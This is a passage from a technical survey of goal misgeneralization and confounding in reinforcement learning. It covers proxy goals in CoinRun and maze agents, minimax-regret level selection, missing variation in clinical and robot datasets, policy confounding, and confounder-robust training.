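The algorithm also trains a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the future reward from each state and guides updates to the policy. On 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But in the permeable-wall test, the estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, while the policy continued past it. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same data, so correcting the critic might not be enough to correct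 the policy.

The researchers found other proxies in other games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training, chests were twice as common as keys. When keys were twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for opening chests, but in training it was close enough and gave more frequent feedback.

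### Variation of the right kind

In CoinRun, agents ran past the coin far less often in the test when only 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 in a set of 100,000) had the coin in a random place. Larger shares improved the result further.

The coin may not need to appear everywhere in the level during training, either. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent on levels with the coin somewhere in the rightmost 20%. In the test, the agent also found coins in the rest of the level.

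Agents needed more variation in mazes than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and trained agents on regions of different sizes. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. This may be because a mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese when the region is small, so the wrong policy loses little reward, whereas an agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun can lose the whole reward.

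### Levels that distinguish the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) turned these observations into a theory. Its central idea is the *distinguishing level*, where following the proxy goal can reduce the agent's reward.

For a level θ and a policy π, let V(π, θ) be the expected return under the true goal. The policy's regret in that level is

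G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing, with margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret greater than C.

If the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner of the maze, a level with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, because the same route is shortest for both goals. A level with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing if the mouse can reach the cheese. If walls cut the cheese off, every policy earns zero reward on the true goal, so the level is non-distinguishing. Counting all levels with the cheese outside the corner therefore slightly overstates the number of distinguishing levels.

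The theory describes the change from training to deployment as an increase in the share of distinguishing levels, from α to β. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

### Why average reward permits the wrong goal

Domain randomization aims to maximize the average return over the training distribution, but in practice it only gets close to the maximum. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let ε be the shortfall.

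Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem proves that when α is no greater than ε, some policy has an average training return within ε of the best possible, but is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than βC of the true reward there.

The proof constructs such a policy, which does what is best for the proxy goal in every level. This policy loses no return in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the full range of returns, in the distinguishing levels, so its average loss is at most α. For example, if the cheese has moved in 1% of levels, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. A training run that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may end with that policy, which could earn almost nothing if the cheese has moved in every deployment level.

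The theorem shows only that this can happen. Many policies, including good ones, lie within ε of the best average, and the outcome depends on which of them the network and training algorithm tend to produce.

### Why worst-case regret does not

The alternative to maximizing the average return is to minimize the largest regret, an objective called *minimax expected regret*. The agent trains against an *adversary*, a procedure that searches for levels where the current policy has high regret.

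The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible average return in deployment. The argument has three steps:

1. If the policy observes the whole level, it can in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of that optimum has an average regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels.
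3. The deployment distribution is one of those distributions.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the share α, because the adversary can choose the distinguishing levels at any frequency, however rare they are in the training distribution. If the adversary falls short of the highest regret by η, the bound becomes ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible distribution of levels must be an approximate solution to the minimax regret problem.

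The adversary should maximize regret rather than minimize the agent's reward. The lowest rewards come from levels that no policy can solve, and the agent learns nothing from them. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret discards it. In a maze experiment with a reward-minimizing adversary, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels it drew from. The resulting agents failed even in ordinary levels.

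### When part of the level is hidden

The first step of the argument fails if the agent cannot observe everything that matters about a level, which is usually the case with a confounder. In the bandit, the agent does not observe γ, so no policy can be best at both γ = 1 and γ = −1. The best policy for each environment earns 0.98. A policy that ignores X₁ earns 0.80 in both, a regret of 0.18, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

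Minimax regret therefore leads to the policy that ignores the cue, however the data are divided among the environments. The policy learned from pooled data depends on that division, and when nine-tenths of the records come from γ = 1, it has a regret of 0.56 at γ = −1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, with a weaker guarantee. The bound grows by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst case and in deployment. In the bandit, if every deployment environment has γ = −1, the unavoidable regret in deployment is zero. The policy can then fall up to 0.18 short under the bound, and its actual loss is 0.18.

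The difference can be much larger. If the set also contained an environment where every policy had a regret of at least 0.5, the agent could have a regret of up to 0.5 at γ = 1 and γ = −1 without increasing its worst-case regret, so the objective would give it no incentive to improve there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using a refinement from earlier work, which orders the objectives so that training keeps reducing regret in other levels once the worst case cannot be reduced further.

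### Three grid worlds

The experiments testing the theory use three mazes on a 13-by-13 grid, in which a mouse moves up, down, left or right for at most 128 steps. A generator makes each square a wall with 25% probability. It then produces either ordinary levels, which are mostly non-distinguishing, or mostly distinguishing levels.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
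|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. All test levels came from the distinguishing generator. Agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps in the first two worlds and 400 million in the third.

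Plain domain randomization drew new levels in these proportions throughout training. The researchers compared it with two methods that choose levels by regret.

*Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it samples new levels, runs the current policy in them to estimate its regret, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates, but does not train the policy. In the other rounds it trains the policy on levels from the buffer and updates their regret estimates. If the policy always heads for the corner, its regret is close to zero when the cheese is there and close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere and within reach. Levels with reachable cheese outside the corner therefore accumulate in the buffer.

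*ACCEL* does the same but also edits levels. After each training round, it makes 12 small random changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It adds an edited level to the buffer if the policy has high regret on it. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, and never changed the number of keys or chests. They could therefore produce new distinguishing levels only from existing ones.

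Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. The practical estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. An *oracle* instead computes the true maximum with a graph algorithm, which is possible in small mazes but not in most real tasks. Results with the oracle show how well the methods could perform with better estimates.

### How many distinguishing levels each method needed

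Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they scored well on the proxy goal but earned little of the true reward, so they were competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

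Selecting levels by regret lowered the threshold in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method found the cheese reliably when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, including 0.001%.

If each of the 256 parallel simulations received one new level per sampling round, ACCEL sampled about 1.6 million levels in a run of 200 million training steps, and only about 16 of them came from the distinguishing generator. ACCEL could keep those levels, train on them repeatedly and fill its buffer with variations of them, whereas domain randomization would have used each one once and discarded it.

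Training for longer also gives the agent more experience of rare levels, and the first theorem suggests that this should help by reducing ε. In tests on Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, domain randomization did not match the performance that most regret-based methods had reached within 200 million steps, even after 1,500 million. The regret-based runs took up to twice as long for the same number of steps, because they had to estimate regret. This extra time does not explain their advantage at the smaller shares, since domain randomization fell short there with 7.5 times as many steps.

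The thresholds varied between tasks. In CoinRun, 2% was enough for a large improvement, while two of the grid worlds needed about 10%. Even within one world, the threshold depended on how the agent's observation encoded the level. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish the easier target. When they encoded each once, domain randomization was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Agents apparently need more evidence to stop relying on a cue that is easy to detect, which fits de Haan and colleagues' finding that a false cue can look more informative than a true cause.

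In a further experiment on Cheese in the Corner, the distinguishing levels used in training placed the cheese only within a square region around the corner, while the test placed it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly for every size of region. The regret-based methods increased the share of the distinguishing levels in training, and in some cases their agents learned to find the cheese anywhere.

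### Where regret-based selection fails

Level replay can only repeat levels it has already sampled, so if no training level is distinguishing, its buffer never contains one. The version of ACCEL in the main experiments has the same limit because its edits cannot turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

ACCEL agents learned the true goal even when the original generator produced 0% distinguishing levels, provided the last edit could move the cheese to a random square or change the numbers of keys and chests. The adversary then produced distinguishing levels itself. This held with both the practical estimator and the oracle. The designers do not have to know which proxy goal the agent will adopt, but they do have to allow edits that change the cheese's position. In CoinRun, an editor that rearranged platforms and enemies but always left the coin at the end would not help.

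Errors in the regret estimates caused the clearest failure. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than domain randomization. Suppose the best route in a level opens three chests, but the agent has spent most of its time collecting keys and has never opened more than one chest. The estimator treats one chest as the maximum, so an agent that opens one appears to have no regret, although its true regret is about two. The agent is less likely to get a high return by chance in levels where chests are scarce, which are the distinguishing levels. The estimator is therefore more likely to underestimate regret in those levels, and the adversary failed to increase their share.

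ACCEL's greater flexibility seems to have made this worse, since the same biased estimates affected level replay less. With the oracle, ACCEL performed well in this world. Estimating the best possible return is therefore a serious obstacle in larger tasks, where no graph algorithm can compute it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the maximum, or using a critic's predictions. The CoinRun results are a reason for caution about using a critic, because the critic there had itself learned a proxy.

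The researchers moved the cheese to every possible square in one maze and measured each agent's return. Agents trained with the more advanced methods handled more positions, but some, even from successful runs, still failed at certain positions.

The approach also rests on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. The first is that once a method has identified distinguishing levels, designers can train the agent in them, through a simulator or a learned model of the world. The second is that some distinguishing levels are available before deployment. If every available level is non-distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy goal has zero regret in all of them, so regret can't be used to tell the true goal from the proxy.

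This training also depends on the reward being correct in the distinguishing levels. It is easy to reward an agent correctly for reaching a piece of cheese, wherever the cheese is. In less artificial tasks, designers write the reward with ordinary situations in mind, so it is most likely to be wrong in the rare situations that an adversary looks for. Regret is the agent's shortfall under the reward as written, so selecting levels by regret would train the agent more on those mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave this problem to future work, and suggest methods that treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage the agent to act safely.

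## Why the needed variation is often missing in practice

Ding and colleagues point out that methods for training on several environments assume someone can supply environments with different values of the confounder, which is not always true in the real world. The assumption can fail in six ways. Developers may not know what the confounder is, or may know but be unable to change it. The confounder may be the same at every site where they collect data, or vary less there than it will after deployment. The environment labels may be missing from the data. The useful relations may also change along with the confounder, leaving the agent no invariant relations to learn.

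### Causes that nobody recorded

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning system for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its training data covered 17,083 patients from six teaching-hospital intensive care units in Boston. The system assigns each four-hour block of a patient's stay to one of 750 states and suggests doses for that block.

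Two patients with the same recorded state may have looked quite different to the doctor at the bedside. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI systems for sepsis care, notes that a clinician's overall impression of a patient does not appear in the records, and that these systems assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true".

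An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Half of the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors can see which is which, but the files do not record it. A stronger drug lowers the death rate in both groups.

| Patients | Share given the stronger drug | Deaths with it | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Mildly ill | 20% | 5% | 10% |
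| All, as the files show them | 50% | 25% | 16% |

A policy trained on the last row learns never to give the drug. That policy would raise the overall death rate from 20.5% under the doctors' decisions to 25%. Giving the drug to everyone would lower it to 17.5%.

Developers who suspect a hidden variable can guess what it is and add it to the data, but a plausible guess may not help. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* tested models that predict which patients will return to hospital. The models generally did worse at a new site than at the site where they were trained. Adding four measures of socioeconomic status hardly changed the results.

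The same difficulty affects simulators. Ding and colleagues note that complex systems contain so many factors that it is hard to decide which to randomize. Designers may overlook a confounder even when it is among the variables they measure.

### Causes that nobody can change

In the invented example, data from a hospital that gave the stronger drug to half of each group would expose the error. There, 17.5% of patients who got the drug would die, compared with 25% of those who didn't, the reverse of the first hospital's pattern. But doctors who believe the drug helps the severely ill will not withhold it from half of them to create a training environment. Randomized trials are possible when doctors are uncertain which treatment is better, but a policy that adjusts doses every few hours involves far more choices than a trial can usually compare.

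Researchers therefore tend to use old records to evaluate medical policies as well as to train them. *Does reinforcement learning improve outcomes* (2024), a systematic review of reinforcement learning in intensive care, found no study that had demonstrated better patient outcomes. Every study reported that its policy outperformed the clinicians, but all relied on retrospective evaluation, and the reviewers rated them all at high risk of bias.

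The invented hospital shows how a harmful policy can pass such an evaluation. The standard method estimates a new policy's results from the patients whose treatment matched it. For the policy that never gives the drug, these are the patients who did not receive it, 16% of whom died. The policy therefore appears to reduce deaths from 20.5% to 16%, but it would actually increase them to 25%. The evaluation does not detect this error because the hidden variable biases it in the same direction as the training.

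In driving, safety limits how much variation an agent can experience, since a car that is still learning should not practise among real pedestrians who ignore the lights. Developers also can't create heavy traffic on a quiet evening. In robotics, the main constraint is cost. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that collecting a large, balanced robot dataset from scratch is often prohibitively expensive. Scenes and camera viewpoints are hard to vary much between recordings, and each dataset usually covers a narrow set of predefined skills.

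### Sites that are too much alike

Records from several hospitals help only if the hospitals differ in how they assign treatment. If all six Boston units had followed the treatment rule in the invented example, each would have recorded about 25% deaths with the drug and 16% without. An invariance test would accept this relation because it is the same in every unit.

Some policies are learned and tested on data from only one site. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* describes a policy, learned from one centre's records, for giving drugs that remove excess fluid. The researchers evaluated it on held-out patients and measured its improvement over the doctors in 1,000 resamples. Resampling shows how much the estimate could vary by chance, but it cannot show how the policy would perform elsewhere, because all the patients come from the same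 centre.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system already in wide use. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (33% sensitivity), and about seven in eight of its alarms were false (12% positive predictive value). The cause cannot be determined from these figures, and confounding is only one possibility.

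Even when the training sites differ, the deployment site may fall outside their range. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges* (2022) compared a Dutch group of sepsis patients with patients from MIMIC-III, the Boston database that also supplied the AI Clinician's training data. Septic shock occurred in 31.3% of the Dutch group and 23.3% of the Boston group, and the time to shock also differed. The different rate of shock puts the Dutch hospital outside the conditions that the Boston units cover, though it does not by itself mean that any cue has changed its meaning. The study also found obstacles to transferring the predictors and the outcome definition between hospitals, so adding a distant hospital as a training environment can take considerable work before any comparison begins.

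For driving, the measured performance losses come from the simulated tasks of Ding and colleagues. A company that collects data in a few cities during one summer faces the same kind of risk, because brightness, weather and traffic may be correlated in every city it has recorded. However, the simulations used strong correlations that were deliberately introduced and then broken, so the figures are not an estimate of how much performance would drop in a move between two real cities.

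### Merged records without labels

Even if the confounder varied widely in the data, a learner cannot compare environments if nobody recorded which environment each data point came from. In the warfarin study, the experimenters had to replace the missing environment labels with ones based on the racial composition of the research groups.

Labels can also be too coarse. MIMIC-III covers admissions from 2001 to 2012. The review of sepsis systems lists changes in practice over time as one reason such models become less accurate. If doctors changed their treatment rule in 2006, the records contain two environments, and a learner given only the hospital's name will merge them. Xing and colleagues found a similar problem in robot data, where some collections with a single name consist of several separate clusters of images.

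### When the useful relation changes too

In the one-step bandit, the relation between X₂ and the reward was the same in every environment. Suppose instead that the environment changes this relation as well, so that action 0 pays

R = κX₂ + U + noise,

and action 1 pays −(κX₂ + U) + noise. In one environment κ and γ are both 1, and in the other both are −1.

The features X₁ and X₂ have the same joint distribution in both environments, but the expected reward for action 0 is X₂ + 0.5X₁ in the first and −(X₂ + 0.5X₁) in the second. A policy based on these features therefore has opposite expected rewards in the two environments, so its worst case can't be better than zero, which is what tossing a coin would achieve. An agent that knew which environment it was in could average 0.98 in both. Training on more environments of these two kinds cannot close that gap, because the agent still wouldn't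 know which kind it was in.

The psychiatric readmission study contains indirect evidence of such a change. A model can do worse at a new hospital because the patients there differ, for example by being older. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to training patients who resembled those at the new hospital. If the mix of patients had been the whole problem, this should have recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it recovered very little. This suggests that the relation between the features and readmission differed between hospitals. However, the correction would also have recovered little if the patients differed in unrecorded ways, or if too few training patients resembled those at the new hospital.

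In such cases, data from the new site may be necessary. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* reports that a model of patients' everyday functioning lost accuracy in a large group of nursing homes. Adapting the model to local data recovered much of the lost accuracy, and more local data generally improved it further.

### How merged datasets create false cues

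Combining robot datasets from many laboratories to get varied environments can introduce confounding instead. If each laboratory recorded its own tasks in its own room, the background predicts the task in the combined data, even if the two are unrelated within each laboratory's data. The laboratory is the confounder because it determines both the background and the task.

Xing and colleagues studied this in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes contributed by many groups. They asked three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the component datasets. All three instead tried to pick up a coke can, a task that occurs only in a different component dataset. These policies learn by imitation, but the problem lies in the data, so it would also affect a reinforcement learning agent trained on the same episodes.

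The mathematics is simple for two equally large datasets that have no task and no camera viewpoint in common. The viewpoint then reveals which dataset an episode came from, and this provides exactly one bit of information about the task. Dividing that bit by the average entropy of tasks and viewpoints gives

normalized mutual information = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is zero and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each dataset, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still provides its one bit, but this only narrows eight tasks down to four, so a policy cannot succeed by looking at the viewpoint alone.

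Overlap between the datasets weakens the link further. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on the measure that reaches zero when both datasets contain the same tasks and the same viewpoints. The bound as printed cannot hold in general, because the measure also depends on how often each task and viewpoint appears. Suppose one laboratory uses camera A in 90% of its episodes and a cup in 90%, while another uses each in 10%. Both datasets contain every combination, but 82% of the pooled episodes filmed by camera A still involve the cup.

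The researchers tested the theory in simulation by training policies on two datasets, then testing them on tasks from one dataset seen from the viewpoints of the other. Policies that had always failed these tests began to succeed when each dataset covered a wider range of viewpoints, or when the two ranges were closer together. More object positions per dataset also helped, except for a policy that received no language instructions. One of the three models, π0, also relied on the false cue, even though it had already trained on large robot datasets.

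In one experiment, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint reduced success on swapped combinations to zero. This split the two datasets into ten small ones, each with a single task.

They also fine-tuned π0 on a physical arm with two cameras and two objects, with each object filmed by only one camera. When the pairings were swapped, the arm succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the task paired with that camera in training. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behaviour. The third object weakens the correlation but does not remove it, because each original object still appears with only one camera. If the third object made up half of each dataset, the normalized measure would fall from 1 to 0.4. Weakening the correlation was apparently enough to make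 the instruction more useful to the policy than the viewpoint.

### How an agent narrows its own experience

The environment can also contain variation that the agent doesn't experience. Suau gives the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine, and enters the printer room only when it needs copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so it goes through the printer room and returns with a copy that nobody wanted. The robot could have learned in this office that being in the printer room doesn't always mean copies are needed, but it had stopped taking that route to get coffee.

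Early in training, an agent tries many routes, so its location is a poor guide to its task. As it settles on the best route, the same few sequences of states fill its training data, and the network can drop information that those sequences make redundant. Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. Adding more environments does not help if the same route is best in all of them.

Suau and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, in three small grid worlds. PPO trains only on data from its current policy, while DQN also trains on stored experience from earlier ones. They regularly tested the agents in modified versions of these worlds that forced them off their usual route. In one, a diversion sign pushed the agent into a row it never otherwise visited. PPO's return in the modified worlds rose at first, then fell once the agent had committed to a route, while its return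 in the ordinary worlds remained high. DQN performed optimally in both versions.

Stored experience protected DQN because it came from many policies, each with its own correlation between location and task. The protection depended on how far back the stored experience went. In the T-shaped maze, agents that kept the last 100,000 steps coped with the ice, but agents that kept only 10,000 got worse. Keeping 10,000 steps was enough when the share of random actions, which starts at 100% and declines during training, fell to 10% instead of zero.

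Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze. Random noise was not enough in the corridor with the key and the door, probably because a few random steps rarely take the agent to the door without passing the key. Random actions can also cause accidents in some systems.

Suau's later work examines whether the training rule itself can weaken the habit. Policy-gradient methods make each sampled action more likely in proportion to a score. If the score is the return, every successful trip makes the usual action at each location more likely. The *advantage* subtracts the average return of all the situations that the network treats as the same. Suau shows that it equals

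(1 − p)(Q − Q̃),

where p is the probability of this state and action among all those the network does not distinguish, Q is their expected return, and Q̃ is the average expected return of the others. If p is 0.99, the common case gets a weight of only 0.01, while a rare alternative gets 0.99. Frequent successes therefore no longer drown out the few trips on which the habit fails.

In three simple environments, agents trained with the advantage handled unusual routes, while agents trained with returns did not. But PPO normally uses advantages too, and it failed in the earlier experiments, so using advantages is not a reliable protection. Suau reports that batch size and the common practice of rescaling advantages strongly affect what the network learns, which may explain the difference. Weighting also cannot make up for situations that never occur in the data.

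All of this evidence comes from grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic tasks. Doctors' habits may narrow medical records in a similar way. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) tried to predict changes in the severity of sepsis and found, in preliminary results, that knowing the clinicians' actions did not significantly improve the predictions. The paper suggests that a lack of diversity in the recorded actions and outcomes is one reason learned treatment policies often look spurious to clinicians. If similar patients nearly always receive similar treatment, the records contain little information about what another treatment would do. Weak treatment effects or coarse measurements could also explain why the actions did not improve the predictions.

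### What simulators and world models can supply

Simulators can easily produce new weather, traffic and kitchens. Generative world models, which are networks trained on recordings to predict what an agent would observe next, could do the same for scenes that nobody has programmed. How far these tools can make missing variation a temporary problem depends on why the variation is missing.

The case for simulation is strongest when developers know the confounder but cannot change it in the real world. A driving simulator can fill the streets with traffic on any evening without endangering anyone. Ding and colleagues compare this randomization to a randomized controlled trial. Simulation can also help with policy confounding, since a simulator can start the agent at the door without the key, or in the printer room with an order for coffee.

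Xing and colleagues tested a generative version of this idea on their physical arm. They used an image model to redraw every recording from the other camera's viewpoint, so that both objects appeared in front of both cameras. Success on the swapped combinations rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 75% for real demonstrations with a third object. These figures are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 trials per condition. If so, the difference between 55% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

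If the difference is real, the generated images may have introduced a new cue. For each camera, the images of one object were real and those of the other were generated, so any visible flaw in the generated images would have indicated the task. Such flaws are absent when the arm works with a real camera. Xing and colleagues mention artefacts and the computation required as obstacles to using the method on very large datasets.

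Editing images to swap objects between scenes lowered a score for carrying out the wrong task from 0.8 to 0.25 on the physical robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. The experiments measured the tendency to follow the false cue rather than success at the task.

An unknown confounder is much harder to simulate. Designers cannot add a setting for a factor they have not thought of, and a model trained on recordings tends to reproduce the correlations in them. A world model trained only on quiet evenings will generate quiet evenings unless someone prompts it for something else. In the invented hospital, a patient simulator fitted to the files would predict that 25% of patients die with the stronger drug and 16% without it. A policy trained on a million of these simulated patients would still learn to withhold the drug.

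If the confounder was the same at every site, or varied too little, a simulator can widen its range once someone decides to include it. The simulated consequences then lie outside the recorded data, so they are only as good as the designers' knowledge or the model's extrapolation. That may be adequate for the appearance of a kitchen, but a medical simulator would have to extrapolate a patient's response to an unusual dose, which is what the developers need to find out.

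A simulator can store its own settings, so new simulated data can be labeled, but this does not label old records. If the useful relation changes with the environment, simulation can reproduce the conflict between environments without resolving it. Simulation could still help train an agent to work out which environment it is in, provided the agent gets some evidence about this after deployment.

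### Checks before relying on a set of environments

The easiest check is to tabulate, for each task-irrelevant feature developers can name, how often each of its values occurs with each task or relevant condition. In the driving data of Ding and colleagues, such a table would have shown no busy evenings and no empty days. Developers should check frequencies as well as empty cells, since two laboratories can share every combination and still leave a strong correlation. The check cannot detect missing variation in features that nobody tabulated.

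For images, Xing and colleagues offer a measure that requires no list of features. A pretrained network converts each image to a list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is exp(−t·d²), where d is the distance between their lists and t determines how close two images must be to count as similar. The *diversity* of one dataset is 1 divided by the average similarity within it, and the *disparity* of several datasets is 1 divided by the average similarity between them. Low diversity combined with high disparity suggests that each dataset covers a narrow range of images and overlaps little with the others. Xing and colleagues found this pattern in Open X-Embodiment. Its component datasets were far less diverse than common image datasets, and even DROID, a recent dataset designed for greater diversity, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than those image datasets.

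These scores measure how spread out the images are, but not whether a feature predicts the task. In the experiment where each task got its own viewpoint, a dataset's visual diversity would probably have risen while success on swapped combinations fell to zero. The researchers also could not measure diversity in the factors that matter for the task, such as object positions.

Testing the trained policy gives more direct evidence. Developers can swap combinations, as in the robot experiments, or force the agent off its usual route, as in the grid worlds. The second test is worth repeating throughout training, because PPO's weakness appeared only after the agent had settled on a route and did not affect its ordinary return. Both tests cover only cues that testers can manipulate. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not identify which false cues the policies trained on Open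 X-Embodiment rely on.

A developer can also hold out a whole environment, such as one hospital, and test the policy there. This can reveal a false cue, but it can also make one look reliable. In the original bandit, a policy trained at γ = 1 scores 0.87 at γ = 0.5, and a policy trained at γ = 0.5 scores 0.97 at γ = 1. Both beat the 0.80 of a policy that ignores the cue, so a developer with only these two environments would conclude from either test that the cue was worth keeping, even though it would mislead the agent if γ became −1.

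Agreement among a few sites is also weaker evidence than it seems. If six hospitals chosen independently at random all show the same relation, it could still be different in up to 39% of hospitals, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reducing that figure to 5% would take 59 hospitals. Even these figures are optimistic for units in one city, because such units are likely to resemble one another more than randomly chosen ones would.

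## Substitutes when varied environments are not available

If nobody can vary the confounder, developers need a substitute for the missing environments. This could be knowledge of which features are irrelevant, a model that predicts unseen situations, extra information about how the data arose, or an expert who can step in.

### Altering the data by hand

*Data augmentation* makes altered copies of training records, such as recoloured images, and keeps the recorded action and reward. In the one-step bandit, X₁ is the false cue and X₂ affects the reward directly. With data from γ = 1, shuffling the values of X₁ across half the records would cut the pooled policy's weight on X₁ from 0.5 to 0.25. Shuffling them across all records would cut the weight to zero, and the policy would earn 0.80 in every environment.

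However, a developer cannot tell from data at γ = 1 alone which feature to shuffle. Shuffling X₂ by mistake would produce a policy that relies entirely on X₁ and earns 0.56 at γ = 1 but −0.56 at γ = −1.

When a feature is a separate number, a developer who knows it is irrelevant can delete it. Augmentation is more useful for images, where no single input encodes a feature such as the colour of a cube. Ding and colleagues note that image transformations require strong domain knowledge and do not carry over to other types of input. Such transformations also do not help when both correlated features matter, as with the height and distance of a door handle, because the recorded action no longer suits the altered image.

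### A worst case over the confounder

The method of Ding and colleagues works without anyone naming the irrelevant feature. It builds on *robust reinforcement learning*, which looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of possible environments. The set usually contains every transition rule within a distance σ of the one in training. A small set covers noise, such as a car being slightly to the left of its expected position, but leaves out busy evenings. A set large enough to include busy evenings also includes cars that appear from nowhere, and a policy trained against those will be far too cautious.

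Ding and colleagues apply the worst case to the hidden confounder instead. In training, the confounder cₜ follows a distribution P₀ at each step. The robust value of a policy π is

V_robust(π) = min V(π, P), over all distributions P of the confounder within a distance σ of P₀.

The rules that turn the confounder into traffic and brightness stay fixed, so the set can include a busy evening without including impossible traffic. Ding and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this objective always exists.

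The paper also proves that ordinary robust training can do much worse under this objective. The proof uses a task with T steps that gives a reward of 1 in the first step. The agent's first action determines whether it receives 1 in every remaining step or nothing more.

| First action | Remaining reward if c = 0 | Remaining reward if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T − 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | T − 1 |

In training, c is always 0, so action 0 is best. Ordinary robust training lets an adversary divert the agent to a state with no reward, but this doesn't improve either action. The agent therefore still prefers action 0, unless the uncertainty set is so large that both actions appear to earn nothing. If T is 100 and the probability of c = 1 can rise to 0.75, always choosing action 0 earns 25.75 on average in the worst case, while choosing each action with equal probability guarantees an average of 50.5.

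According to the theorem, the gap is at least T/8 whenever σ > ½, with distance measured as the change in probability. The printed proof supports this only for σ ≥ 0.75, because it relies on a distribution that smaller sets do not contain. For smaller σ, the construction gives a gap of (T − 1)(σ − ½). When σ = 0.6 and T = 100, this gap is 9.9, below the theorem's bound of 12.5. A different training distribution may repair the proof.

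Robustness can also reduce the reward under the training conditions. In this example, the coin-tossing policy earns 50.5 there too, while action 0 earns 100. The agent cannot observe c, so it can only hedge. The driving example is more favourable, since an agent that responds to the vehicles it sees can do well by day and at night.

### Building the missing combinations

The agent cannot compute this worst case directly, because it knows neither the confounder nor its effects. The practical algorithm, RSC-SAC, approximates a change in the confounder by recombining stored states:

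1. Run the policy and store each state, action, reward and next state.
2. In each training batch, select a share β of the records at random.
3. In each selected record, pick one component of the state at random. Replace its value with that of another record in the batch, chosen to differ as much as possible in this component and as little as possible in the others.
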